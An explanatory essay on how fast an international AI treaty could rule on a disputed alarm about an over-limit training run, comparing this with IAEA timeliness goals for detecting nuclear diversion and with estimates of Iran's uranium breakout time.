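# Investigation time and breakout time for disputed AI training runs

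## AI treaties, hardware alarms and why timing matters

Several research groups have proposed treaties that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Such a treaty needs monitoring, since rival states will not take each other's word that they are complying. It also needs a procedure for cases where monitoring suggests a violation and the accused state denies it. The training can continue during the inquiry. Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem with uranium and plutonium, and have had to work out how soon they must detect a diversion for the warning to be useful. For AI, inspectors would need to compare how long the inquiry will take with how long the suspected training still needs.

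### A disputed alarm

Suppose a treaty bans training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations by a chip. A member state has a data center with 100,000 AI chips, linked so that they can all work on one job, and monitoring hardware installed under the treaty. The hardware reports a training run over the limit. The state replies that the device is faulty and that its chips have only been answering users' questions.

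That report is an *alarm*, a sign that a cluster may be breaking the treaty, before anyone has ruled on whether it is. The 100,000 chips are the *flagged cluster*, and the state that controls them is the *accused state*.

The case is invented, but *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a similar one. In it, the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. A joint technical secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories and asks for access when the evidence suggests a breach. Among other questions, Daley asks whether this design would detect a breach soon enough to be useful.

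### Why treaties count computation

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. During training, chips pass data through the model, compare its output with a target, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this a very large number of times. A *training run* is the whole process, from the first adjustment to the finished model. Using the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called *inference* and does not change the weights.

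The size of a run is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × seconds

A limit on total compute does not determine how long a run lasts. A handful of chips would need years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 100,000 modern chips can get there in less than a day. The run in our case may therefore cross the treaty limit near its beginning and continue for weeks or months toward a much larger total. The end of the run is what matters for the inquiry, not when it crosses the limit.

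Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give one argument for counting operations rather than testing what a model can do. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants a halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability. They point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities, and that a test of the finished model comes too late for a treaty meant to prevent the model from ever existing. Computation leaves physical traces during training. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain that a coalition of states could track.

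The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The upper limit is strict enough to prohibit new runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which by the draft's figures took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively.

FLOP is an imperfect measure of danger, though, and it gets worse with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a run one ninth the size gives the same result. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed roughly sevenfold on its own. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the term "enforcement breaking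 point" for the threshold at which dangerous training needs too little computation for a given enforcement policy to work. Well before that point, the same trend leaves less time for an inquiry, because a flagged cluster that needs a third of the operations finishes in a third of the time. This is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on algorithms as well as training.

### What monitoring hardware can report

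A monitor first has to tell training from inference. *Article VII*, an annotated version of MIRI's treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, explains that with 2025 algorithms, training needs much more data traffic between chips than inference does. Low-bandwidth cables would effectively confine a cluster to inference, and where the cables are fast, the traffic on them is evidence of which one is running.

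One way to collect that evidence is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* finds taps most viable on the links between a data center and the outside world, where they would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data center. Taps on the internal links would probably have to be phased in. But a training run's heavy traffic flows mostly on the internal links, so the cheaper external taps are less informative in a case like ours.

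*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes a more ambitious system. The evidence it captures can identify each forward pass (one trip of data through a model) and show when and on what hardware it ran. Several trusted computers of different kinds then repeat computations as a check. Such a system could support a report as specific as the one in our case, which counts the operations and lists the chips involved.

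Even a specific report can be disputed. The device may have malfunctioned. It may have worked correctly but applied rules that misclassify lawful activity, for instance by counting several small permitted runs as one. Or the accused state may really be training a prohibited model. The state would probably deny the accusation in all three cases, so a denial does little to show which explanation is true.

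Arms control negotiators have dealt with ambiguous measurements before. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. On-site inspections would have helped, but they also created opportunities for spying. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept, not figures derived by technical experts. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

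Better sensors would reduce the doubt in the AI case, but someone would still have to rule on disputes. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to the idea of "trustless" verification because the parties must still trust the monitoring hardware, the rules that classify what it records, the standards of evidence and the body that resolves disputes. The objection seems right as far as it goes. An accused state can claim that the device is faulty and, if that fails, dispute the classification rules, and so on down the list. Each challenge takes time, and each may be made in good faith.

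### The timeline of the case

Five intervals describe how the case unfolds. The numbers of days below are invented, purely to show how the intervals fit together.

| Interval | From | To | Days in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Start of the violation | Alarm | 10 |
| Inquiry time | Alarm | Authoritative ruling on whether there was a violation | 60 |
| Response delay | Ruling | Moment when a countermeasure takes effect | 15 |
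| Remaining run time | Alarm | End of the suspected training run | 90 |
| Breakout time | Start of the prohibited effort | Result that the treaty exists to prevent | 100 |

Suppose a training run starts on day 0 and would finish on day 100. An alarm on day 10 starts a 60-day inquiry, which ends in a ruling on day 70, and the chips stop 15 days later, on day 85. If the inquiry took 85 days instead, perhaps because the accused state demanded a second examination of the device, the ruling would come on day 95 and the chips would stop on day 110, ten days after the model was complete. The treaty can prevent the model's completion only if the inquiry and the response together take less time than the run has left when the alarm comes. If the alarm came on day 40, only 60 days would remain for both.

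Stopping the chips on day 110 still prevents the next run, but the finished model is a file that its owner can copy and move. Scher and colleagues note that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm through inference, states must control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures.

In the example, breakout time equals the length of the run only because the cluster already exists and the finished model is itself the result to prevent. If a state first had to build its data center, breakout would take far longer. Scher and colleagues worry that under their own plan, which lets existing chips keep operating under supervision, a state that decided to flout the agreement might move quickly and leave others little time to stop it. They estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.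 They accept the shorter breakout time to keep existing AI services available, and rely on strong verification and the will to enforce. Their plan therefore depends heavily on a fast inquiry.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how fast states must respond to secret AI progress. It uses a coarser division, with a detection delay followed by a single "implementation delay" that lasts until the response is complete. As the paper points out, monitoring can expose a secret advance and still leave the country that made it better off than if it had complied. When an alarm is disputed, it helps to split the implementation delay at the ruling, because the two parts have different remedies. A denial lengthens the inquiry before the ruling, while the response time afterward depends on what the other states have prepared.

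### Proposals and politics in December 2026

The case is hypothetical, because no treaty that limits AI training in this way is in force as of December 2026 and the monitoring is unfinished. Friedman observes that one of the leading proposals calls for declarations and retrofits covering about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power, even though, according to the proposal's own assessment, many of the essential verification systems do not yet exist.

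The MIRI draft, from November 2025, is the more restrictive of the two proposals most relevant here. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with both countries on the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and impose a halt that could last decades. Any concentration of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting a project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist, and they propose building up to it in stages.

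The other proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind the earlier scenario *AI 2027*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a detailed story of what governments should do, and the group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Countries declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training runs, probably with checks that declared chips perform only inference. After long negotiations, training resumes under rules that require frontier companies to disclose their algorithms. The plan also puts new data centers in third countries where the rival power could reach them, so that neither side expects to keep its chips if the deal collapses.

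During Plan A's pause, any new training is a violation, so an inquiry after an alarm only has to establish whether the chips were training. Under the MIRI draft, it may also have to establish how much training they did and whether someone had approved it. Our case follows the MIRI draft, which gives the accused state more to argue about.

Governments have so far only issued declarations. In September 2026, more than twenty leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Of these declarations, it comes closest to proposing a body that might one day rule on an alarm.

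The Paris Call followed on November 9. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, commit to common evaluation methods, incident reporting and rapid alerts. Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down their models' operations, "including during training and internal use". Such a mechanism could in principle halt a disputed run, but the declaration gives no outside body the power to trigger it, and it sets no limit on computation and no deadlines. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Two weeks later President Macron said 18 heads of state and government had signed, as reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Neither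 the United States nor China appears on the September list or on the Paris list of November 9, and any treaty of the kind in our case would depend on both countries.

On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He urged member states to develop it within a year and give it credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The elements he listed include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, but not a ceiling on training. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so others will have to follow up.

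Whoever eventually drafts a binding limit on AI training will have to work out whether a ruling on an alarm can arrive before the run ends. If it can't, they will have to decide what other states may do to the cluster in the meantime, given that its owner may be innocent.

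## How the IAEA sets deadlines for detecting diversion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their civilian uranium and plutonium out of bombs. Nearly all of these states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and obliges them to let the agency's inspectors verify their nuclear material. The agency calls this system *safeguards* and the removal of material from peaceful use *diversion*.

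The 1972 model agreement between the agency and these states aims at "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, and at deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. It gives no figures for "timely" or "significant". According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a group of outside experts who advise the agency worked on the problem for several years. In 1977 they proposed figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them on that basis. Larrimore, a retired IAEA official who helped draft the agency's inspection rules, writes in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the goals for timely detection stayed in place for 40 years with one exception.

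### The amount that matters

Inspectors can't investigate every small loss of nuclear material, so they need to know how large a loss would be serious. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the smallest amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235. Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors, would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon, and its significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for material that a state would lose in manufacture. Cochran considers them much too high.

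At some plants, inspectors can't tell when someone has crossed the threshold. Where material moves through pipes and tanks as liquid or powder, the operator's records never quite match what is there. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, consider a large plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, with measurements accurate to about 1 percent. A loss there would have to reach about 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities, before accounting alone had a 95 percent chance of revealing it. Cameras and seals partly compensate for this, but not in every part of such a plant.

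### The time a state would need

*Conversion time* is how long a state would take to turn nuclear material into the finished metal components of a weapon. It depends on the starting material. *Direct-use* material, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. *Indirect-use* material, such as low-enriched uranium, must go through one of those steps first. Direct-use material takes longer to convert if it has been irradiated in a reactor and contains radioactive fission products.

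To estimate these times, the IAEA assumes that a state already has all the facilities it needs, has rehearsed the work with substitute materials, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the device. The estimate ends when the metal components are finished, and it excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA added the assumption that the state follows a plan designed to keep the risk of discovery low until it has at least one device.

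Most states are probably far less prepared than this. But the agency's standard inspection rules are based on the assumption that inspectors cannot rule out this level of preparation, and the preparations may not appear in nuclear material accounts. The estimate is therefore meant to describe a fast route for a well-prepared violator rather than to predict what a typical state would do.

In the 2001 edition, *detection time* is the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and it should roughly match the conversion time. Inspectors then have one target, the *timeliness goal*, for each broad category of material.

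| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use material, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated direct-use material, in compounds and mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Irradiated direct-use material, such as plutonium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Indirect-use material, such as low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are the same in both editions of the glossary. The 2022 edition refers to the timeliness goals without listing them, so the last column comes from the 2001 edition. The goal equals the longest conversion time for irradiated and indirect-use material, and exceeds it for unirradiated direct-use material.

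### From goal to inspection schedule

A state could take a significant quantity all at once, which the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, or remove small amounts over many months. To catch gradual removal, inspectors compare the operator's records with a full stocktaking, usually once a year. The timeliness goals address abrupt diversion by setting how often inspectors must check between stocktakings. A store of separated plutonium needs a check about once a month, spent fuel every three months, and low-enriched fuel once a year. The agency developed one set of procedures for each type of facility and applied it, with small changes, to every facility of that type (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, 2020).

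The checks have not always happened on schedule. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that in 2000 inspectors fully met the timeliness goals for direct-use material at 85 percent of the facilities that held it, and partly met them at another 7 percent. Partly meeting the goals could mean completing the required work in only a little over 70 percent of the intervals. By 2015 the agency's annual implementation report no longer included such figures. Cochran blames limited resources and resistance from member states for inspections that are less frequent than the goals require.

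Inspectors can carry out a check on time and still not know whether material was diverted. If they cannot account for some plutonium, it may be stuck as residue inside the equipment, and the operator may have to dismantle and clean the equipment to find out. Kuperman and colleagues point out that inspectors may well raise a false alarm if they report a possible diversion immediately, but may miss the deadline if they wait for an explanation.

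The advisory group's guidelines call for at least a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion and a false-alarm rate below 5 percent. With the same instruments, though, inspectors who want to catch more diversions have to accept more false alarms. False alarms interrupt the plant's work, and if there are too many, operators may ignore them or switch the system off. Whoever sets the sensitivity of a monitor on an AI cluster will face the same tradeoff.

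### Whether a month is soon enough

Cochran wrote his paper for a 2005 conference organized by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a US research group, and King's College. He accepts the IAEA's estimate that making weapon components from material in metal form takes 7 to 10 days. As a check, he calculates that Los Alamos must have made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. The IAEA's goal of detecting diversion within one month puzzles him, because a state that took the material just after an inspection, and worked as fast as the IAEA assumes, could have finished components about three weeks before the inspectors returned.

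He recommends setting each goal at the lower end of the conversion range, which for metal would be about a week. But he doesn't think this would be enough. Even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or for the agency's staff to write a report and its Board of Governors, the member states that oversee it, to take the matter to the UN Security Council. So his main remedy is to keep separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and the plants that can make them, out of states without nuclear weapons.

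Safeguards arguably work largely by deterrence, which the IAEA lists among their objectives. A government may decide against diverting plutonium if it expects the world to know within a month, even if it could have weapon components by then. Unpredictable visits strengthen this effect. If inspectors came at random moments, on average once every 30 days, a violator would face about a 28 percent chance of a visit within the first 10 days. The IAEA accepts that deterrence is essentially impossible to quantify. Deterrence should work best on a government that depends on trade and allies, and worst on one that has already decided to build a weapon whatever the consequences.

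The other reply is that the IAEA bases its conversion times on the assumption that a state has secret facilities, and some states probably have none. In its 2001 glossary, the agency allows longer detection times for states it has concluded have no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Such a state would have to build its facilities first, which would take time and might attract attention. This is a reasonable argument for relaxing the goals in those states, but Cochran's point still applies to the rest. For them, the agency assumes that the facilities exist, estimates that converting metal takes 7 to 10 days, and still sets a detection goal of one month.

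### Longer deadlines for some states

The IAEA began to look systematically for undeclared activities after 1991, when the world learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, but as Carlson and colleagues explain, the agency then had no procedures for finding a program with no obvious links to declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If a state has one in force and the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activities, the agency can draw the *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use.

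The agency can then relax some inspections. The only change to the goals in those 40 years came with this reform, when the IAEA lengthened the goal for spent fuel from three months to a year for reactors in states with the broader conclusion. According to Larrimore, the agency assumed that inspectors would probably detect secret preparations for extracting the plutonium.

Since then the agency has begun drawing up a separate plan for each state, known as a *state-level approach*. Its staff map the plausible routes by which the state could acquire a significant quantity of weapon-usable material. For each route they decide how likely inspectors should be to detect a violation, and how quickly. They consider six factors, including the state's technical capabilities and its record of cooperation. The agency has changed its definition of detection time to fit this approach. The 2001 glossary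 treated it as a maximum, while the 2022 edition defines it as an estimate of the time available to detect a step along such a route.

The IAEA (2014) assured member states that the approach adds no rights or obligations for either side, and that accounting for nuclear material stays at the core of safeguards. The states might have worried that individual plans would mean unequal obligations.

Kuperman and colleagues argue that relaxed inspections at declared sites are safe only if the agency can find every secret facility in the country and the state cannot send the material abroad for processing. They doubt both conditions. Larrimore raises the related question of what should determine how often inspectors look for undeclared activities. With a declared stock of plutonium, inspectors know what could go missing and can start from its conversion time, but with a secret program they don't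 know what the state has or how far along it is. An AI treaty would face the same problem with secret data centers, since a timetable based on a known cluster does not help with one that nobody has found.

### After detection

A timeliness goal limits only one of the five intervals in the disputed AI alarm, the detection delay. It sets no deadline for ruling on a disputed finding or for other states to respond.

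The agency's inspection rules set time limits for resolving *anomalies*, such as missing material, tampered equipment or a refusal to let inspectors in. According to FDD, inspectors fully met the timeliness goal at a facility only if they also kept to these limits. The agency used the limits to measure how well safeguards were working at that facility. When inspectors missed one, the agency reviewed the reasons and asked the state to make any necessary corrections. FDD stresses that a missed goal is not in itself evidence of diversion. The time limit could therefore pass while an accused state was still arguing its case, and the agency would record a shortfall without having reached a verdict.

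The formal steps are slower or have no fixed length. The agency usually sends the state a preliminary statement of inspection results within 60 days of the inspection, which is twice the timeliness goal for separated plutonium. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it calls on the state to remedy this "forthwith", which is not defined in days, and reports the matter to the Security Council. Some disputes have lasted for years.

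Conversion time starts at the diversion, so if detection takes as long as conversion, no time remains for an inquiry or a response. Larrimore thinks safeguards should mainly give governments early warning, so that they can act before a state has a weapon. Under the IAEA's figures for separated plutonium, however, the warning could come after the weapon components are finished.

### What carries over to AI

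The IAEA's basic method transfers well to training runs, because it derives the deadline from the violator's fastest route. The equivalent assumptions would be that the state already has its data center running, its chips linked, its data ready and its code tested on small, permitted runs, and that only the training itself is left to do.

Deadlines could also vary by cluster, as they do by nuclear material. A cluster with fast internal cables resembles separated plutonium because it could start training at once. If slow cables confine a cluster to inference, its owner would have to rewire it before training on it, and chips in storage would need a data center. Monitors could allow more time in both of these cases.

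But an AI treaty should not copy the rule that detection time roughly equals conversion time. If its drafters expect disputes, they need to subtract the time for the inquiry and the response from the breakout time before they set the deadline for detection. In the earlier example, breakout took 100 days, the inquiry 60 and the response 15, so the alarm would have to come by day 25.

AI also has no agreed counterpart to the significant quantity. The amount of plutonium a weapon needs depends on physics, and the IAEA could keep its figure of 8 kilograms unchanged between editions of its glossary, although critics may dispute it. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. The limit in the MIRI draft is one group's proposal, and any such limit would have to come down as algorithms improve.

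Computation is also harder to measure again than plutonium. An inspector who doubts a figure for plutonium can often remeasure the material, but once a chip has performed an operation, only records of it are left, and in a dispute the accused state may challenge those records. States would therefore have to agree on an amount of computation, how to count it and how often to lower it. Until they do, inspectors can estimate how fast a cluster runs, but not how long it would need to produce what the treaty is supposed to prevent.

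## How nuclear breakout time is estimated

Analysts estimate a country's breakout time from the plants and uranium it has, whereas the IAEA's conversion times are the same for every state. The best-known public breakout estimates are for Iran.

In nuclear policy, *breakout time* usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. In the AI example, breakout ends with the result the treaty exists to prevent. Most nuclear estimates end earlier, because they exclude the time needed to turn the material into a weapon. This has caused a good deal of confusion about how close Iran was to having a bomb.

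### What goes into an estimate

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, reactor fuel typically less than 5 percent, and weapon-grade uranium about 90 percent. Enrichment plants raise the uranium-235 share with gas centrifuges.

An estimate has four main inputs: how much uranium the state has, how far it has already enriched it, how much enrichment its centrifuges can do in a day, and how much weapon-grade uranium a bomb needs. The calculation resembles the one for a training run:

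time = enrichment work remaining ÷ enrichment work per day

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to reach weapon grade. A country with a stock at 20 percent therefore has only about a tenth of the enrichment work left.

Iran Watch, a website of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, has published estimates of how long hypothetical secret plants would take to produce enough uranium for five weapons. One of these plants is about the size of Fordow, an Iranian plant built deep underground. The estimates show how much the inputs matter.

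| Starting material | Plant the size of Fordow | Plant half that size |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to 5 percent | 5 months | 10 months |
| Natural uranium | 1 year 4 months | 2 years 9 months |

Halving a plant's enrichment capacity doubles the breakout time. The starting material matters far more, since a state that starts with uranium enriched to 60 percent needs less than a thirtieth of the time required by one that starts with natural uranium.

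Breakout time also depends on how much enriched uranium is needed. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, estimate that a plant of roughly the same size, starting with natural uranium, would take four months to make enough for one weapon and twenty months for five. A more powerful type of centrifuge would cut the four months to two and a half. They also assume that a weapon needs less uranium than the IAEA's significant quantity, which makes all their times shorter.

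These are all minimum times, which assume that the plant already exists and its machines run without interruption. Analysts who want a more realistic figure have to judge how many machines would break, how quickly the state could rearrange them for higher enrichment, and how much material it would waste. For older centrifuges they can draw on years of IAEA reports, but newer models have a much shorter public record. This is one reason estimates made at the same time can differ by months.

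### Iran's breakout time from 2013 to 2025

The next table tracks estimates of how long Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon. The 2015 figures come from the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a fact sheet on the outline of that year's nuclear deal. The later US government figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for Congress. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank, made three of the other estimates. *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* (IBTimes UK) reported the first of these, and *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (Bernard, 2023) reported the last.

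| Date | Estimate | Who made or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.0–1.6 months | Institute for Science and International Security |
| April 2015 | 2–3 months | White House |
| Under the 2015 deal | At least 1 year | White House |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months (range 3.1–4.6) | Institute for Science and International Security |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | State Department official |
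| September 2023 | 12 days | Institute for Science and International Security |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week | US Defense Intelligence Agency |

The deal lengthened breakout time by changing the inputs. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, and to enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them. It also agreed to reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, and to enrich no further than 3.67 percent. In January 2019, while Iran was still keeping to these limits, the Trump administration's director of national intelligence gave an estimate of breakout time similar to the Obama administration's.

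After the United States left the deal, Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019, installed more powerful centrifuges and, in April 2021, started enriching to 60 percent. All the inputs to the estimate now shortened the breakout time. Just before the June 2025 strikes, Lincy and Milhollin estimated that Iran would need at least about a week to produce enough uranium for five weapons.

The older figures are less exact than they look. The Arms Control Association dates the estimate of two to three months to before the 2013 interim agreement. Under that agreement, Iran gave up its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent, which should have made breakout slower. But in April 2015 the White House gave two to three months as the current figure. Other changes may have offset the loss of the stock, or the estimate may have been too rough to reflect it.

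### Why negotiators chose a year

The American negotiators first settled on a breakout time, then looked for limits that would produce it. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the Iran Framework Negotiations*, a senior official said that constraints on centrifuges and research "kept us to our objective expressed as this breakout time of a year". The official said the broader aim was confidence that Iran would not pursue a weapon, and timely detection if it did.

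Supporters of the deal saw the year as a buffer. Inspectors would have daily access to Natanz and Fordow, Iran's two known enrichment plants, and might notice a rush to make weapon-grade uranium there within days. Other governments would then have most of a year to agree on what was happening, apply pressure and, if that failed, consider force. With a breakout time of two months, they would have had only a few weeks. Cochran had a similar worry about the IAEA's one-month goal.

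Twelve months looks like a round number that the negotiators thought they could get and defend, since nothing about enrichment makes it a better figure than nine or fifteen. Critics complained that the deal achieved only a year of breakout time, and only for its first decade. The limits on capacity and stocks would have begun to expire in January 2026, and breakout time would have fallen as they expired.

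### Enough material or a finished weapon

In Bernard's article, twelve days is the time Iran would need to produce the fuel for a nuclear weapon, although the headline presents it as the time to the weapon itself. Iran would still have to convert the uranium to metal components, assemble a working device and fit it to a missile or another delivery system.

Estimates of how long this further work would take vary widely. According to the Congressional Research Service, US intelligence thought in 2015 that Iran would need a year for everything except producing the material. A State Department official still estimated about a year in 2022, but in 2023 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Congress it would take "several months", without explaining the assumptions. According to a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020, Iran would need six months to produce the material and about two years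 to build a bomb.

The choice of end point affects how much the 2015 deal seems to have achieved. US intelligence assumed that Iran could enrich uranium and prepare the rest of the weapon at the same time, so the slower task would largely determine the total time. Before the deal, enriching enough uranium would have taken two to three months and the other work about a year. Under the deal, each would have taken about a year. The deal therefore made enriching enough uranium take at least four times as long, but the total time to a weapon may have stayed close to a year.

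The Iran deal may still have been useful, because enrichment takes large plants that inspectors can watch, whereas people can make a bomb's other components in laboratories that are hard to find. Once a state has removed a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from a known plant, other governments may have no clear target left. This is the best reason for defining breakout time as the time needed to produce the material, rather than a finished bomb. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) gives a different reason, that producing the material is the "long pole in the tent", meaning the slowest step. That was no longer true of Iran by 2022, when US officials estimated that it would need about a week to produce the material and about a year for the other work.

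The Arms Control Association warns that counting only the time a state needs to produce enough material for a bomb makes the danger look more immediate than it is. If governments believe they must act before a state has enough uranium, they may see a military strike as the only option, although they would still have some time after that point. The association also doubts that a state would accept the consequences of breaking out for one untested bomb. FPRI (2015), a US think tank, likewise argues that one bomb's worth of uranium would not be much of an achievement, because Iran would first have to conduct a test. A state that wants several weapons needs more material, which gives inspectors longer to notice.

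The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* sets the end point earlier, counting highly enriched uranium whether or not Iran enriches it to 90 percent. On that definition, a state with a large enough stock of 60 percent uranium has already broken out.

### After the strikes of June 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The bombing also ended most inspections. By November 2026 Iran had not let the IAEA return to the bombed sites, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency could not verify what had happened to an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which it should check every month under its own guidelines.

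Iran's enrichment capacity is just as uncertain. Shortly before the bombing began on June 13, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency has also not monitored Iran's centrifuge production since early 2021, so outsiders cannot say with confidence how many spare machines Iran has.

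Iran Watch concludes that the new breakout time is "impossible to predict" and offers scenarios instead. If most of the uranium and some of the centrifuges are recoverable, Iran might produce enough for a small arsenal in less than a month once it had a secret plant ready. If little or nothing is recoverable, it could take several years.

US intelligence agencies still estimate how long Iran would need, but they count the time to a finished weapon. Three people familiar with their work described the estimate to Reuters in spring 2026, in a report ynetnews carried as *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Before the June 2025 strikes, the agencies thought Iran could produce the uranium for a bomb and build it in about three to six months. They raised this to between nine months and a year after the strikes, and did not change it after two months of renewed war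 in 2026. The new attacks had mostly hit conventional military targets, and as far as analysts knew, Iran still had its uranium.

The strikes added about six months to the time needed to build a weapon. The Defense Intelligence Agency's May 2025 estimate of less than a week was for producing the material, while the later estimate of up to a year is for building a weapon, so the difference of almost a year between them overstates the gain.

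In October 2026 the Congressional Research Service described Iran's current timeline for completing a weapon as unclear. Israel has killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks this has made it much less clear whether Iran could build a working bomb. One US government document describes Iran's nuclear program as "significantly degraded" and another as "obliterated", according to the service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs*.

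A new deal might not restore the old margin. *Coming Up Short*, a Strategic Simplicity blog post from around the same time as the Reuters report, estimates with a deliberately crude calculation that breakout would take only six or seven months even if an agreement left Iran with no enriched uranium and no installed centrifuges. This is because Iran can now install better machines much faster than in 2015. The post assumes that Iran has enough centrifuges in storage or can make them quickly, which may no longer be true. But the calculation shows that breakout time depends on how fast a state can add capacity after it starts, which is easy to overlook.

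### What a single number leaves out

The most serious objection to breakout estimates is that they tend to measure a route countries are unlikely to take. The one-year figure was based on Iran using its declared plants, where inspectors were most likely to catch it. US intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use secret plants, which the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calls "sneak-out". Lincy and Milhollin write that no country has ever diverted material from inspected sites and raced for a bomb, probably because it would risk being caught before it succeeded and would invite an attack.

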